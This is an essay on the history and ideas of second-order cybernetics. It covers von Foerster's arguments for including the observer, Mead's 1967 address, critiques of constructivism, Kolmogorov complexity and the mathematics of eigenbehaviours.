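# Second-order cybernetics: putting the observer inside the system

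## What is second-order cybernetics, and where did it come from?

Second-order cybernetics is a branch of cybernetics in which researchers study observers, including themselves. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. It developed in the 1940s around the idea of feedback, and by the usual account its early practitioners described systems from outside, as an engineer describes an engine. From the late 1960s Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who ran a laboratory at the University of Illinois, argued that cyberneticians also have to describe the observer. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville, in *The purpose of cybernetics* (2024), dates second-order cybernetics to between about 1968 and 1975.

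### Feedback and the missing author

Von Foerster, in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), a collection of his essays, illustrates the subject with a girl who wants to walk into a lit room. Her eyes register how far her hand is from the light switch, her muscles move the hand, her eyes register the distance that remains, and her muscles correct the movement, until finger meets switch. Feedback is this return of an action's result as a signal that shapes the next action. No two reaches follow the same path, and yet the light goes on. Tying shoelaces is similar: people do it in thousands of slightly different ways and end up with tied shoes. Von Foerster thought this put such behaviour beyond the physicist, who would have to compute every movement from the starting position of the laces, whereas someone who knows the goal can simply forecast the outcome. (That is a little hard on physics.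 The forecast covers only the end state, and it fails if a lace snaps.)

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, taking the word from the Greek for steersman. The subtitle, *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, reflects his main idea that loops like the girl's occur in both animals and machines, so one theory can cover them. Bernard Scott, who took part in the later movement, recounts in his history *Second-order Cybernetics* (2004) that engineers, neurologists, psychologists and economists had been building similar models under different names.

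Many of these people met at the Macy conferences, which the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded. According to an essay from the Dubberly design office, there were ten between 1946 and 1953, attended by physicists, mathematicians, psychiatrists and anthropologists. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired them. Von Foerster came to his first in 1949, days after landing in New York, to present a theory of memory. By his own count, he knew about twenty words of English. The group found his theory interesting but his delivery abominable, and made him editor of the proceedings so that he would learn the language. He says he then proposed renaming the conference "Cybernetics" because he could not pronounce the old name, which began "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms".

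People later called work of this kind first-order cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in systems that the scientist describes from outside. Von Foerster liked to quote Wiener's phrase that the behaviour of such systems "may be interpreted as directed toward the attainment of a goal", which doesn't mention who does the interpreting. A first-order account of the girl includes an eye, a hand, a switch and a goal, but leaves out the person who chose to watch her. That observer decided that she wanted a lit room, and drew the edge of the system around eye, hand and switch, which excluded, say, a parent who had asked for some light. A second observer might think she was playing with the switch, and would then describe a different system with a different goal from the same movements.

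Leaving the observer out of a description of a thermostat does little harm, since the thermostat's makers can say what it is for. The omission is harder to excuse with families, firms and governments, where the cybernetician is often a member or a paid adviser. Von Foerster opposed this habit and called it an outright error.

### Mead's question to a new society

The first push came from the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had taken part in the early Macy meetings. In 1967 she gave the keynote address at the first symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics. She recalled with some disappointment that the Macy participants had hoped cybernetics would give them a common language for research across disciplines. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said, in a passage the society later posted as *A quote from Margaret Mead’s 1967 ‘Cybernetics of Cybernetics’*.

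Mead was also airing an old grievance. Ben Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, traces it to Atlanta in December 1955, where scholars were founding a society for general systems theory, a related attempt at a science of all kinds of systems. Mead found the proceedings stereotyped. When she suggested that the founders use their own theory to work out what size and kind of society they wanted and how it should grow, they laughed at her.

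In 1967 she put the same challenge to the cyberneticians, this time as a speaker. In her closing passage, published by the American Society for Cybernetics (2010), she asked the members to consider "what in thunder we are founding". She asked how many members they wanted, from which groups, and how they would communicate with colleagues in the Soviet Union, where cybernetics was developing separately. She also asked how they would keep the membership from aging until young people no longer wanted to join a society of people they could not talk to. She suggested setting a date for the society's death, perhaps ten years off, which they could extend like any contract. She wanted them to look at the society as a system with requirements, limits and possibilities of growth, and to run it accordingly.

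These are practical questions about an organisation, not about perception or what an observer contributes to a description. Von Foerster took the step from Mead's question to a theory of observers, beginning with a piece of editing.

Von Foerster was preparing the symposium's proceedings for print. Mead rarely read from a script or gave her talks titles, so he sent her a transcript and asked for corrections and a title. She did not reply, even to a telegram. When he telephoned the New York museum where she was a curator, the staff said she was away among the Papuans, or the Trobrianders, or the Samoans. So he edited the speech himself. It had struck him that she spoke "about cybernetics in a cybernetical way", and he called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". It came out in 1968, which is probably why both he and Glanville give that as the year of the speech, though Sweeting cites a 1967 transcript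 among Mead's papers.

The movement's founding phrase is therefore von Foerster's, and it shifts the emphasis of Mead's argument towards his interests. Two readings fit the text of her address better than the title does. Sweeting judges her proposal broader and closer to practice than von Foerster's later work on individual cognition and observation. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who heard the address, took its main point to be that cyberneticians should answer for how their systems were changing society.

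### Naming the two orders

Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois in 1958, and it had closed by the time he retired in 1976. Scott lists among its visitors the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the management theorist Stafford Beer, the English cybernetician Gordon Pask, and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose theory of living systems became the biological half of the movement.

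In 1974 students at the laboratory produced a book, also titled *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, from a course in which they examined cybernetic texts using the principles those texts put forward. Its subtitle, *The Control of Control and the Communication of Communication*, takes "control" and "communication" from Wiener's subtitle and applies each to itself. This is a fair summary of the method, in which a student who has learned what control is asks what controls the people who write about it.

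Scott credits von Foerster with drawing the distinction between two orders of cybernetics in that year. Its best-known statement is in a short conference address he published in 1979, where he proposed calling the cybernetics of observed systems first-order and the cybernetics of observing systems second-order. For him, an observer is someone who can make descriptions. The girl at the switch can be studied as an observed system, a loop of eye, hand and goal. Studying her as an observing system raises the question of how there comes to be a switch for her at all, and the same question then applies to the person studying her.

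That last clause is more important than the slogan suggests. A neurologist who maps how patients see is studying observing systems, so the work literally fits the definition, even though the neurologist stays as far outside the account as any engineer. Von Foerster wanted the theorist to be part of the account. In a later lecture he started from the remark that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain. A complete theory of the brain must then account for its own writing, so its writer must account for herself. Second-order cybernetics is the study of observing systems, including the cybernetician.

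In 1979 he also said that his distinction agreed with one Pask had made in a 1969 paper, between two ways an observer enters a system. In a first-order stipulation, the observer enters by stating the system's purpose, for example that a device is there to keep the room warm. In a second-order stipulation, the observer enters by stating his own purpose, for example that he is studying the device because he wants to sell a better one.

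The two versions overlap but are not the same. Von Foerster's depends on what someone studies, and Pask's on whose purpose someone states. The salesman meets Pask's version by stating his own purpose, but he has studied only a heater. Conversely, a person could develop a theory of observing that covers its author and never state the theory's purpose. Von Foerster treated the two versions as one because by then he was largely interested in social questions. He argued that if the members of a society do not state their own purposes, someone else will do it for them, and they will be able to excuse themselves when things go wrong by saying they were only obeying orders. This argument depends on Pask's version, since the term "observing system" does not refer to purposes.

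### Why not a third order?

In an interview after his lecture on ethics in Paris, von Foerster discussed the orders of cybernetics with Yveline Rey. When Rey objected that she explores nothing when she turns on a light, he invented a "zero-order" cybernetics for behaviour that has structure but on which nobody reflects. At the first order, people reflect on their behaviour and need notions such as feedback and goal. At the second, they reflect on their reflecting. Rey asked for a third order. He answered that she could have one, but it would create nothing new, because at the second order one has already "stepped into the circle that closes upon itself".

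Von Foerster's second-order cybernetics is a theory of observing in general, so it also covers the theorist's own observing. Suppose Anna describes a thermostat and Ben describes Anna describing it. If second-order cybernetics were simply what Ben does, Ben would be missing from his own account just as Anna was from hers. Clara would have to describe Ben, somebody else would have to describe Clara, and so on without end. A theory of observing avoids this regress because Ben's describing is itself a case of observing. Similarly, "word" is itself a word, so nobody needs a special higher term for it. Von Foerster's own example was purpose. One can ask what purpose the notion of purpose serves, and then what purpose that question serves, and the second question is still about purpose.

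For this to succeed, a theory must be able to take itself as an object without contradiction, and "second-order" must mean self-application rather than the second in a series of levels. Von Foerster believed that two new calculi, one of them Varela's, had secured the first condition. Some later writers have nevertheless proposed a third order, in which the participant observer appears within a wider social or ecological setting, but few have accepted it. On von Foerster's view, the proposal widens the subject without raising its order, and his 1979 address already treated two observers joined by language as the nucleus of a society. He seems to be right about that, but a theory that covers Ben as one observer among others may still miss his particular prejudices, and it takes someone like Clara to point them out.

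### How new was it?

In *Recursively Contextual Identity*, Silverman (2023) finds that people use "first-order" and "second-order" for kinds of system, for stances a person may take, and for historical phases. Only the historical use implies that an older cybernetics without observers ended around 1970, and there is fair evidence against that. Silverman quotes the mathematician Louis Kauffman: "Perhaps there never was a first-order cybernetics".

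The most often cited firsthand accounts come from Mead and her former husband Gregory Bateson, who was also an anthropologist and a Macy participant. In 1976 the two talked to Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, for his magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*. They said that they and Wiener had understood themselves as participant observers, the anthropologist's term for researchers who take part in the life they study. Bateson said that engineers draw a box with an input and an output and study the box, while Wiener studied the whole circuit of organism and environment, which includes the person studying it.

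This is a late recollection, though. It dates from two years after the laboratory's book, when the idea was circulating, and it reached print through an editor who had his own enthusiasms. Jamie Allen, writing on a site for the history of anthropology, describes the printed encounter as "highly editorialized and composed".

Documents from the time are stronger evidence. Sweeting has found extracts from a letter Bateson wrote to Mead from wartime Ceylon in December 1944, and thinks it may be the exchange behind her Atlanta proposal. Bateson was planning a school of anthropology. He worked out the proportions of teachers to students and of newcomers to old hands, and wanted new members to arrive slowly enough not to swamp the school's way of thinking. He was applying a theory of how cultures form people to the people who held the theory, more than a year before the first Macy conference. Scott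 also cites Ashby's 1956 textbook, which defines cybernetics as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". On Scott's reading, outside events disturb such a system, and it makes what sense it can of the disturbance rather than taking in ready-made information. This is close to what Maturana and von Foerster would say about observers more than a decade later.

Second-order cybernetics thus involved largely the same people as early cybernetics and the same interest in circularity. Von Foerster sometimes described it as a break with scientists who had forbidden even the thought of including the observer, and sometimes as something that crept up on the early cyberneticians while they were studying circular processes in other things. The second account fits Bateson's letter and Ashby's textbook better, but neither contains von Foerster's demand that a theory of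 observers account for the person writing it. Bateson's plan concerns a school, and Ashby's definition covers the systems he studied but not Ashby himself.

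## Why did von Foerster say the observer must be included?

Von Foerster argued for including the observer in lectures over about twenty years, using several arguments that he seldom kept apart. Near the start of *Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things*, a 1972 lecture, he says that Einstein showed that observations are relative to the observer's point of view, and that Heisenberg showed that observing disturbs the thing observed. He concludes that science needs a theory of the observer, and adds that whoever writes it will have to account for writing it. He makes all these claims in less than a page, though most of them could be true even if the others were false.

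Von Foerster's lectures contain five separate claims, and a scene he described to a congress of family therapists in Paris helps to distinguish them. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) recalls watching through a one-way mirror as a therapist worked with a family of four, and turning off the sound to see what was left.

- Participation: the observer's acts change what is observed. The family talks differently because the therapist is in the room.
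- Self-application: a complete theory of observers must cover the person who writes it. If the therapist has a theory of how people misread each other, it also covers how she reads this family.
- Relativity: properties such as order or information depend on who describes and in what language. A quarrel that is chaos in the vocabulary of good manners may be quite regular in the vocabulary of alliances.
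- Construction: objects are products of the observer's own activity. The "conflict" she sees is something that her own looking and naming have put together.
- Responsibility: whether one is part of the universe or apart from it is a choice for which one is responsible. She decides whether she is a spectator of this family or a party to what becomes of it.

Von Foerster, silent behind his mirror, changed almost nothing in the room, so the participation claim hardly applied to him. The other four claims, if true, applied to him as much as to her.

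### Can a description leave out its author?

Von Foerster's best-known argument is his attack on objectivity in his 1979 address, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. He stated objectivity as a rule: "The properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." But nobody could make a description, he said, without properties that allow for describing. In Paris he said that if you take away the observer's ability to observe and describe, no observation or description is left. He concluded that the rule is nonsense, and that "subjectivity" is no better, since the negation of a nonsensical sentence is also nonsense.

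The trouble is that "enter" has two meanings in the rule that an observer's properties should not enter the description of what he observes. A surveyor needs eyesight to make a map, but you can't learn anything about her eyes from reading it. Von Foerster shows that every description has an author with certain abilities, but scientists use the rule to mean that the content of a description should not vary with the person who wrote it. Graham Berrisford (2017) makes this point with the example of Newton in *Von Foerster's ideas*, a critical essay on his own website. People apply the laws of motion without knowing anything about Newton, and only need to know the language in which he stated them.

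Von Foerster's example in the same address is better than his argument. He says American judges periodically try to list the properties that make a thing obscene, but if Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. That seems right, but if Mr X says the painting weighs four kilos, we learn about the painting, and anyone with a scale can check whether he is right. We can tell which sort of statement we have by comparing what different observers report. Berrisford uses "objective" in roughly this sense, for knowledge that isn't confined to one person and that others can check, and he treats objectivity as a matter of degree.

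Von Foerster himself relied on people checking their observations against each other's. To demonstrate the blind spot, he told his audience to close the left eye, stare at a printed star with the right, and move the page until a black spot beside the star vanished, at twelve to fourteen inches. The demonstration persuades people because it works for all of them. In a lecture in Nuremberg, he considered the lectern in front of him. He saw something there, he touched something there, and the chairman said "There stands a lectern." On the usual view, these reports confirm that there is a lectern. Von Foerster preferred to say that the reports correlate and that a reality emerges from the correlation. But in practice, people compare reports the same way on both views. His criticism is useful as a warning that people who share a blind spot will agree with each other and won't notice that anything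 is missing until someone shows them with a test like the one with the star.

He also thought that the impersonal style of science was a way to avoid responsibility. He complained that editors change "I observed that" to "It can be observed that", and that "it" cannot be responsible for anything. He had a point, but a writer who uses the impersonal form also makes a stronger claim, that other people will see the same thing. The impersonal style may be declining. Glanville cites linguists who found the first person becoming more common in published papers, especially in the physical sciences.

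### The observer in physics

Von Foerster's appeal to Heisenberg supports the participation claim only for very small things because, as Berrisford points out, the uncertainty principle concerns subatomic particles and does not generally carry over to large objects or societies. Berrisford accepts that observers can, for other reasons, change the societies they study, and that anthropologists like Mead were right to worry about it. The participation claim therefore has to be checked case by case. It holds for a therapist, who changes a family by sitting with it, but not for an astronomer observing a galaxy whose light set out before there were astronomers.

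Physics also doesn't support the next step in the 1972 lecture, where von Foerster says that only living organisms qualify as observers, so the theory of the observer is a job for biologists. Neither relativity nor the uncertainty principle requires an account of perception. Einstein's observer is a frame of reference, which a set of clocks and rulers can supply, and Heisenberg's limit applies to an automatic detector as much as to a physicist.

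Glanville compares the relationship between first-order and second-order cybernetics to that between Newton's physics and Einstein's. Newton's physics is good enough for flights to the moon, and first-order cybernetics is good enough for many control systems, but each older theory is a simplified version of the newer one and leaves out the observer. On his account, first-order cybernetics is the case where the link back from the observed to the observer is weak enough to ignore.

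The comparison with Newton and Einstein works quite well for participation. Being watched doesn't change how a thermostat behaves, so an engineer can treat herself as outside it, but it does change how a family behaves. But the comparison also implies that we can calculate the error from leaving the observer out. In physics, we can calculate exactly how far Newton's theory is off. Measurements of time and length differ by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the relative speed and c the speed of light. For a spacecraft leaving for the moon at about 11 kilometres per second, the correction is less than one part in a billion. Second-order cybernetics has no similar formula for working out when a consultant can ignore her own effect on a firm.

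Einstein also gave rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and some quantities, such as the speed of light, are the same for every observer. Von Foerster similarly wanted to find a "description-invariant 'subjective world'", meaning a world that includes the observer and yet stays the same from one description to the next. He looked for it in the mathematics of operations that return their own results. The comparison does not help with self-application, though, because Einstein's theory does not have to explain how Einstein came to write it.

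### The brain that writes the theory

Von Foerster remarked that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so the theory must also apply to its author. The logic is sound and doesn't depend on physics. It also avoids the liar paradox, which arises when a sentence denies its own truth. A theory can include its author among its subjects without doing that.

It is less clear how much follows from this. A complete theory of digestion covers the digestion of the physiologist who wrote it, but this has not led anyone to propose a second-order physiology. The theory does not have to mention her. In his Nuremberg lecture, *Cybernetics of Epistemology*, von Foerster asked for more than a theory that covers its author. He said that we can describe the laws of physics, but that the laws of biology must allow us to deduce the writing of those laws, so that "they have to write themselves."

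That seems too strong. Mechanics covers every falling stone, but to work out where a particular stone will land we also need to know where it started. Likewise, a theory of the brain could cover its author, but we couldn't use it to derive any sentence she wrote without adding facts about her education and what she had been reading that week. The contrast with physics is also doubtful. Brains are physical, so a complete physics would cover the writing of physics in the same way.

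The claim is more useful as a test of consistency. If a theory of knowledge implies that nobody could have good grounds for believing any theory, then nobody has good grounds for believing that one. Von Foerster's construction claim has some difficulty passing this test.

### Is order invented?

Berrisford accepts that we have to know the language of a description, even if we can ignore its author. Von Foerster argued in his lecture *Disorder/Order: Discovery or Invention?* that language is decisive.

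Von Foerster starts from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. If a short text on the tape makes the machine print a long one, he calls the short text a description of the long one, and the long text orderly. The numbers from 0 to 1,000,000 are very orderly, because one short rule, "Each follower equals its precursor + 1", produces them all. He then writes down the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 and challenges the mathematicians in the room to find a rule for it other than copying it out.

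The rule is that the digits are in alphabetical order when spelled in English: eight, five, four, nine, one, seven, six, three, two, zero. His other example was his telephone number, 879-0616, which in binary becomes twenty-four ones and zeros that are hard to remember. So something is ordered if it has a short description, but the length of the description depends on the language, and we invent our languages. He concluded that "disorder and order are our inventions".

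The telephone number doesn't help him much. It is the same number in a longer spelling, and it is no more or less orderly than before. The ten digits make a better case, and a theorem from the 1960s tells us how far it goes. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that prints a given text its Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov. The invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin obtained independently, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts, concerns what happens to this length when the programming language changes. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a number c such that, for every text x,

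|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Here K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language U, and c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is short. Someone writes an interpreter for V in the language U, that is, a program that carries out V's programs. Put this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x, and you have a U program for x that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same works with U and V exchanged. (The languages have to be reasonably economical. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a universal machine that accepts its programs only as long rows of ones, rather as if one had to write 5 as 11111, and the theorem fails for that machine.)

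The ten digits can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, so it takes about 22 bits to pick out one of them. Stating the alphabetical rule in a language without any English would first require spelling out the ten number words, whose forty letters take nearly 190 bits. Copying out the digits is shorter in that language, but the rule may well be shorter in a language that already contains English. So von Foerster is right about his example.

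But suppose we list the whole numbers from one to a million in alphabetical order of their English names. Copying out that list takes about 18.5 million bits. The rule, together with some thirty number words and instructions for combining them, should take a few thousand bits. The list therefore has a very short description in both languages, and the two descriptions differ in length only by the bits needed for those words and instructions.

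Von Foerster could answer that people mostly describe short things, and for short texts the constant can matter more than anything else. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any sequence, there is a machine on which it has minimal complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the example of a universal machine on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other text of the same length. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" choices of machine to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is negligible for a book, but it is far more than the information in a telephone number.

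Even so, no choice of language makes everything orderly. Whatever general-purpose language one picks, there are texts of every length that no program can shorten by more than a fixed amount. This is one of many results that survive a change of machine, according to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), though a few do depend on the machine. (The theorem does not cover the number of steps that a machine needs to print a text, which was von Foerster's measure of complexity. A change of machine can alter that by much more than a constant.)

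Something can also depend on the language without being our invention. We choose the language, but we don't choose how long the shortest description in it will be. The ten digits were already in alphabetical order while the mathematicians were still puzzling over them, so I think anyone who then saw the rule discovered it.

The same holds for information. Von Foerster wrote in 1972 that "the environment contains no information", because what an utterance tells you depends on what you can infer from it. Berrisford borrows an example from Ashby. Two soldiers are prisoners in different countries, and each sends his wife the message "I am well". One country lets prisoners report that they are well, slightly ill or seriously ill. The other permits only "I am well", so there the message means no more than "I am alive". How much each wife learns from the message depends on what she knows about the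 camp's rules. But she did not invent those rules, and if she has them wrong she will draw the wrong conclusion about her husband.

### Does the observer make the objects?

In *On Constructing a Reality*, a 1973 address at a conference on environmental design, von Foerster put the construction claim in its strongest form: "The Environment as We Perceive It Is Our Invention". He supported it with evidence about perception. In one experiment, about 200 people listened to a looped recording of the word "cogitate". After a minute or two they began to hear other words clearly, and between them they reported 758 alternatives, including "card estate", "count to ten" and "marmalade". He also described patients who lose part of their field of vision through a brain injury and do not notice. Weeks later they have trouble controlling an arm or a leg. They recover after a month or two in a blindfold,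 during which they learn to rely on signals from their muscles.

His main argument was about nerve cells. A light-sensitive cell in the eye signals how strongly it has been stimulated, but not that the stimulus was light. He concluded that colours, sounds and warmth must come from the brain's own activity. He also noted that we have about 100 million sensory receptors and 10,000 billion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and inferred that we are 100,000 times more receptive to changes inside us than to changes outside.

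This is good evidence that perception adds a great deal to what reaches the senses, but not that it invents everything. Most of the alternatives von Foerster lists sound something like "cogitate", and we can call them alternatives only because somebody knows what is on the tape. By his own account, a nerve cell encodes how much "at this point on my body", and the point matters because the brain can tell light from sound by which nerves are active. The number of synapses indicates how much processing goes on, but all the material for that processing could still come through the senses.

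The construction claim can also be tested here by applying it to itself. Von Foerster says that "out there" we will find no light or colour, only electromagnetic waves. He presents the waves, the receptors and the synapses as facts about the world and brains. If they are facts, we know some things about our environment that we did not make up. If the neurophysiology is one more invention, it is hard to see how it could show that everything else is invented.

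Ernst von Glasersfeld, a friend of von Foerster's who worked on language and education, held a more careful view, which he named radical constructivism in 1974. He claimed that knowledge fits our experience, but that nobody can show that it also matches a world independent of experience, because we could only compare the two through more experience. Similarly, when a key opens a lock, we learn little about the inside of the lock, because other keys might open it too. Von Glasersfeld did not deny that there is a world beyond experience. He would have called neurophysiology a key that works, so he avoids von Foerster's difficulty, but he has to give up the claim that we invent the environment.

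Berrisford's strongest point against the constructivists is that people trust their lives to the laws of motion. Von Glasersfeld could agree and call those laws extremely viable, his word for knowledge that keeps working. They would still disagree about whether long success is evidence that a theory matches reality. I think it is some evidence, particularly when the theory works in situations nobody had in mind when devising it, since a key cut for one lock doesn't usually open others.

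The neuroscientist Karl Pribram raised a related objection after the lecture on order. He agreed with everything, but asked why things in his laboratory surprised him. Von Foerster replied that Pribram was a very inventive character: "you even invent your surprises." This is a good joke, but it doesn't answer the question. A surprised experimenter expected one result and got another, so his expectation can't have produced the result he got. And if any result can count as the experimenter's invention, it is hard to say what could count against the claim.

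In 1973 von Foerster saw that he might sound like a solipsist, someone who believes that only his own mind exists. He answered with the example of a man in a bowler hat who insists that he is the sole reality and that everyone else is a figment of his imagination. The man must admit that his figments resemble him, and that they may also insist that they are the sole reality. Von Foerster then applied what he called the principle of relativity, which rejects a hypothesis that works for each of two parties separately but not for both together. Earthlings can claim to be at the centre of the universe, and so can Venusians, but both claims fail when the two meet. So the man is not the centre of anything, and reality is what he and the others share, which von Foerster wrote as "Reality = community".

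Von Foerster acknowledged that this argument has a weak point, because the principle of relativity is not a truth of logic and nobody can prove or disprove it. A solipsist can reject it, much as a dreamer need not worry when the people in his dream say that they are dreaming him. In von Foerster's view, each of us is free to accept the principle or reject it.

### Questions that nobody can settle

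Von Foerster built his 1991 lecture on this freedom. Some questions are decidable, he said, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. A decidable question may be very hard, like Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved a few years later, but it still has an answer within the rules of mathematics. Other questions are undecidable in principle, and von Foerster said, "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." He meant that the framework in which we ask a decidable question has already fixed the answer, so we only have to work it out. Where nothing fixes the answer, we are free to choose one and are responsible for our choice. He had expressed a similar preference in *Perception of the Future and the Future of Perception*, where he called a question "illegitimate" if someone already knows the answer, and wished that schools would ask the other kind.

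His example of an undecidable question was the origin of the universe. "Nobody was there to watch it," he said, and people give many answers. Some believe in a single act of creation a few thousand years ago, some in a universe without beginning or end, and some in a Big Bang, whose remnants, he noted, one can hear with large radio antennas.

Those antennas make this a poor example of an undecidable question. Nobody watched the dinosaurs die out either, but palaeontologists study their extinction through the traces they left. The radiation that the antennas pick up is also a trace. A hot, dense early universe should have left it, while the theory of a universe in perpetual equilibrium gave no reason to expect it. This is a large part of why most cosmologists gave up the equilibrium theory. Disagreement doesn't make a question undecidable, as people once disagreed about the shape of the earth.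 There may still be questions that no observation could settle, such as why there is a universe at all. But whether the universe was once hot and dense is an empirical question that observation has answered well.

Von Foerster also drew on Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that formal systems like the one in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* contain statements they can neither prove nor refute. Undecidability in this sense has to be proved, and von Foerster offers no proof that his own questions are undecidable. Choosing a framework also doesn't settle empirical questions as it does questions in arithmetic. An astronomer chooses her theory and her antenna, but she still has to wait to see what the antenna picks up.

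The question von Foerster cared about most was whether we are apart from the universe, looking at it as if through a peephole, or part of it, so that we change ourselves and the universe whenever we act. He held that this question is undecidable in principle and that most people have chosen a side without noticing. He also called the doctrine of objectivity a popular way to avoid responsibility.

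Taken literally, von Foerster's question of whether we are part of the universe or apart from it isn't open. People consist of the same matter as everything else, and their actions have effects even if they see themselves as outside observers. Berrisford's answer, which he imagines Ashby giving, is that the same person can be part of a system in one role and outside it in another. A motorist is part of the traffic when she drives, and at other times she may study the traffic or help to change its rules. People can choose whether to hold themselves responsible for their effects. That choice is important, but it doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge. An engineer who believes that loads and stresses don't depend on what she thinks of them has every reason to feel responsible for her bridge. If it falls down, the objective record of her calculations lets other people hold her to account.

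Von Foerster drew what he called his ethical imperative from responsibility: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Glanville explains that each observer is responsible for his own observations and actions, and that having more options makes this responsibility easier to take up. Von Foerster also distinguished ethics from morals. Moral codes begin when someone who thinks he stands outside the world tells other people "Thou shalt", whereas someone who knows he is inside it can only tell himself "I shall". The imperative as he first worded it in 1973 is addressed to others, but in the lecture on order he gave it a form that fits the distinction better: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

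The imperative is a good warning to therapists and managers, who are often tempted to decide for people. It is harder to follow as a general principle, because giving one person more options can leave another with fewer, and a parent who locks the medicine cabinet removes a choice now to protect the child's later ones. The relativity claim also causes trouble, because the number of choices somebody has depends on how one divides them up. A menu with ten kinds of soup can be counted as ten choices or one. Someone who tries to obey the imperative therefore has to decide which differences between options matter, and the imperative doesn't specify how.

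## Can observing be described mathematically?

Von Foerster wanted a world that includes the observer and still stays the same from one description to the next. His main mathematical attempt to find one is *Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors*, a short paper he presented in Geneva in June 1976 for the eightieth birthday of Jean Piaget, the psychologist who studied how children come to understand objects. In it he tried to explain how a creature with only its own sensations and movements to work with can end up with stable objects. Such an explanation would give the construction claim a mechanism.

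### From movements to objects

When a child squeezes a rubber ball, what she feels depends on how she moves her fingers, and how she moves them next depends on what she feels. Von Foerster wrote this as two functions, s = S(m) for sensations and m = M(s) for movements. Substituting each into the other gives s′ = S(M(s)) and m′ = M(S(m)), so her new sensations are a function of her earlier sensations, and her new movements are a function of her earlier movements.

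Piaget had described a longer loop of this kind in a book of 1975. What the child observes about the object affects what she observes about her own action. This affects how she coordinates her actions and how she relates objects to each other, which changes what she observes about the object, and so on. Von Foerster compressed the loop. He put everything the child observes into one variable, obs, and all her coordinating into one operator, COORD, which is a rule that turns one observation into the next:

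obs₁ = COORD(obs₀), obs₂ = COORD(COORD(obs₀)), and so on.

Then he let the number of repetitions grow without limit:

obs∞ = COORD(COORD(COORD(COORD(…

The starting observation, obs₀, has dropped out of this expression. And because the expression is endless, taking one COORD off the front leaves the same endless expression, which he could again call obs∞. So he arrived at

obs∞ = COORD(obs∞).

A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, meaning that the operation returns it unchanged. Von Foerster called such values eigenvalues, from the German *eigen*, "own", and he called them eigenbehaviours where the thing that repeats is a behaviour. (In ordinary algebra, an eigenvector is something that an operation returns multiplied by a number, and the number is the eigenvalue. A fixed point is the case where the number is 1.)

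He concluded that eigenvalues and objects "cannot be distinguished". On this account, "ball" is the child's name for the pattern that her squeezing, rolling and catching settle into. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) reprints a passage in which he explained the word "token" by comparing objects to the tokens people use to enter the subway. The object stands for the child's stable behaviour, as a token stands for something else.

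Von Foerster saw that this made objects look "exclusively subjective", so he added a second subject. If the child supposes that there is someone else like her, who also supposes that there are others like him, each can treat the token for his or her own behaviour as a token for something in a shared space. As with the man in the bowler hat, this depends on a choice, since nothing in the equation requires the child to suppose that other people exist.

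### Four recursions

The four examples in the paper's appendix are more instructive than its general argument, partly because some of them don't fit that argument.

The simplest operation is "divide by two and add one". Repeating it leads towards 2 from any starting value, because each step halves the distance to 2. Starting from 4, it gives 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Starting from a million, it gets within a thousandth of 2 after thirty steps.

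Von Foerster's next operation is exp(cos x), which takes the cosine of a number and raises e, about 2.718, to that power. He listed three eigenvalues for it. One is a fixed point near 1.303. (His appendix has 1.3029 on one side of the equation and 1.3092 on the other, which is a misprint.) This point is unstable because each step near it multiplies the error by about −1.26. Starting from 1.31, the next values are roughly 1.294, 1.314 and 1.289, each further from the fixed point than the last. The values end up alternating between 2.4452 and 0.4643.

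Neither of those two numbers is an eigenvalue by von Foerster's own equation. As he noted, they are fixed points of the operation applied twice. The starting value also still has some effect. After any large even number of steps, the result will be near 0.4643 if the starting value was 1, and near 2.4452 if it was 2. Von Foerster liked this example because he saw in it a model of two people whose eigenbehaviours keep generating each other.

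His third operation is differentiation, which turns a curve into the curve of its slopes. The exponential curve eˣ has a slope equal to its height everywhere, so differentiation returns it unchanged. The same is true of every multiple of eˣ, such as 2eˣ and 3.7eˣ. For most starting curves, repeated differentiation doesn't lead to any of these except the flat line at zero. The curve x² becomes 2x, then 2, then stays at 0, while sin x returns to itself every four steps.

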